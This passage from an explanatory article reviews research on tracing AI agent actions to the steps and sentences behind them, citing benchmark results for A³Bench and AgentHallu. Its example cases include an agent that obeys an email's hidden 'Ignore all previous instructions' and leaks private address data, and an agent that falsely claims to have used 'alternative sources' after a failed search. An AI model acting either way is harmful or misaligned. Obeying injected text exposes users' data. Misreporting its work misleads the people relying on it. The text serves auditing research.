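Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight records, which did not include the refund case. They designed seven and took one from GAIA, a public test for AI assistants. Llama-3.1-70B produced both the actions and the attributions.

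In one case, an agent opened an email containing the hidden instruction "Ignore all previous instructions" and then sent private address data to an outsider. The method identified the email as the decisive step and the instruction as the decisive sentence. In another, an agent failed to find a report online, claimed to have used "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual. The attribution pointed to details in the user's request rather than to any search result, which suggested that the claim was false.

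To score the sentence stage, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have influenced each action, and kept only those that all five marked. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time and 81.25% for ContextCite, which removes random groups of sentences and fits a simple linear model to the results. These percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, too few cases to establish which method is better.

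Agreement with people's judgement also tests whether an attribution is plausible, not whether it is faithful. The researchers could have checked faithfulness by removing the top-ranked step, rerunning the agent from that point several times, and counting how often it still took the same action. They also did not separately report the accuracy of the first stage, which picks the step, although the sentence stage is of little use if that step is wrong.

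### One action, several questions

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) object in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* that a single "primary" cause is too coarse. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used. An auditor checking whether the cancellation breached policy therefore needs a different part of the record from one checking whether the agent used the wrong number.

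The method therefore takes the auditor's question as an input. It runs three small open models on the record, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the model that acted. Each small model compares the action with an alternative that omits the part the auditor asked about, such as the reservation number. The gradient then shows how strongly each word affects the model's preference between the two, and the method gives extra weight to words related to the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the method selects it. Otherwise, another model chooses among their top-ranked steps.

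The researchers built A³Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agents. They tested the method on 1,041 questions about agents that used GPT-4.1 and compared it with larger models that read the whole record. The method found the right source for 64.5% of questions (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%), compared with 60.4% (57.3% to 63.6%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models. The overall difference is small, but the results varied widely by question type.

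| What the auditor asks | New method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a detail, such as a reservation number, come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The method often attributed a detail to a step that used it instead of the step it came from. In one record, a customer who had moved asked a shop's agent to look up her new address in her order history. The agent found the postcode at step 12, used it for an order at step 17, and then updated her account. The method identified step 17 as the source of the postcode. A company relying on that result to correct a wrong address would have checked the wrong step.

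The best evidence that it matters which question is asked comes from an experiment that changed the question but kept the record and action the same. The researchers scored each ranking of steps as 1 if the right step came first, one half if it came second, and so on. For the original question, the right step averaged 0.671. When they asked about a different aspect of the action, that step's average fell to 0.355, while the step that answered the new question averaged 0.695.

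Liu and colleagues also tested the step score from *The Why Behind the Action*. The score ranked the right step first for between 0.1% and 25.9% of questions, depending on which small model calculated it. This is good evidence that one general ranking cannot answer every auditor's question, but not that the score is wrong about what influenced an agent, because the small models calculated it without the auditor's question and had not chosen the agent's actions. Qian and colleagues had calculated it with the model that chose the actions.

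Even when the question was specific, reviewers questioned the marked source in 17.6% of cases, each time because another step was also a plausible answer. Without these cases, the new method scored 70.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.9%.

A correct answer on A³Bench identifies where something entered the written record, which may differ from what changed the model's output. In tests on agents whose model was open, some smaller models ranked the sources better than the model that had acted. Liu and colleagues say they make no claim about causes inside the acting model. An auditor could use their method to trace a refund to a policy or message, but would have to rerun the agent without that source to learn whether the refund depended on it.

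### Longer records and real organisations

Finding the origin of an agent's mistake gets harder as the record of its steps gets longer. *AgentHallu*, a benchmark by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), contains 693 agent records, of which 443 end in a plausible but wrong answer. The task is to find the earliest step whose correction would have made the answer right. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on records of 11 or more.

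The researchers left out records on which four AI judges fully agreed, so these figures probably understate how well models do on ordinary mistakes. Newer models may also do better. But people found the task difficult too, and initially agreed on the faulty step in only 77.9% of cases. Anyone who asks an LLM to find the mistake in an agent's record should therefore check the answer by correcting that step and rerunning the task from there.

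All these results come from games, simulators and test records, not from agents in use at a hospital or bank. One of Qian and colleagues' cases is a family financial assistant that recommended a $1,000 chair because an expensive laptop had once proved a good purchase for the user, but they wrote that scenario for the test. American bank supervisors exclude agentic AI from their model-risk guidance, so it gives banks no standard for these agents.

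A bank or hospital could start by adding a false memory to a copy of its own agent and running the copy with and without that memory to confirm that it changes the action. It could then check whether the attribution method identifies the memory among all the other steps.
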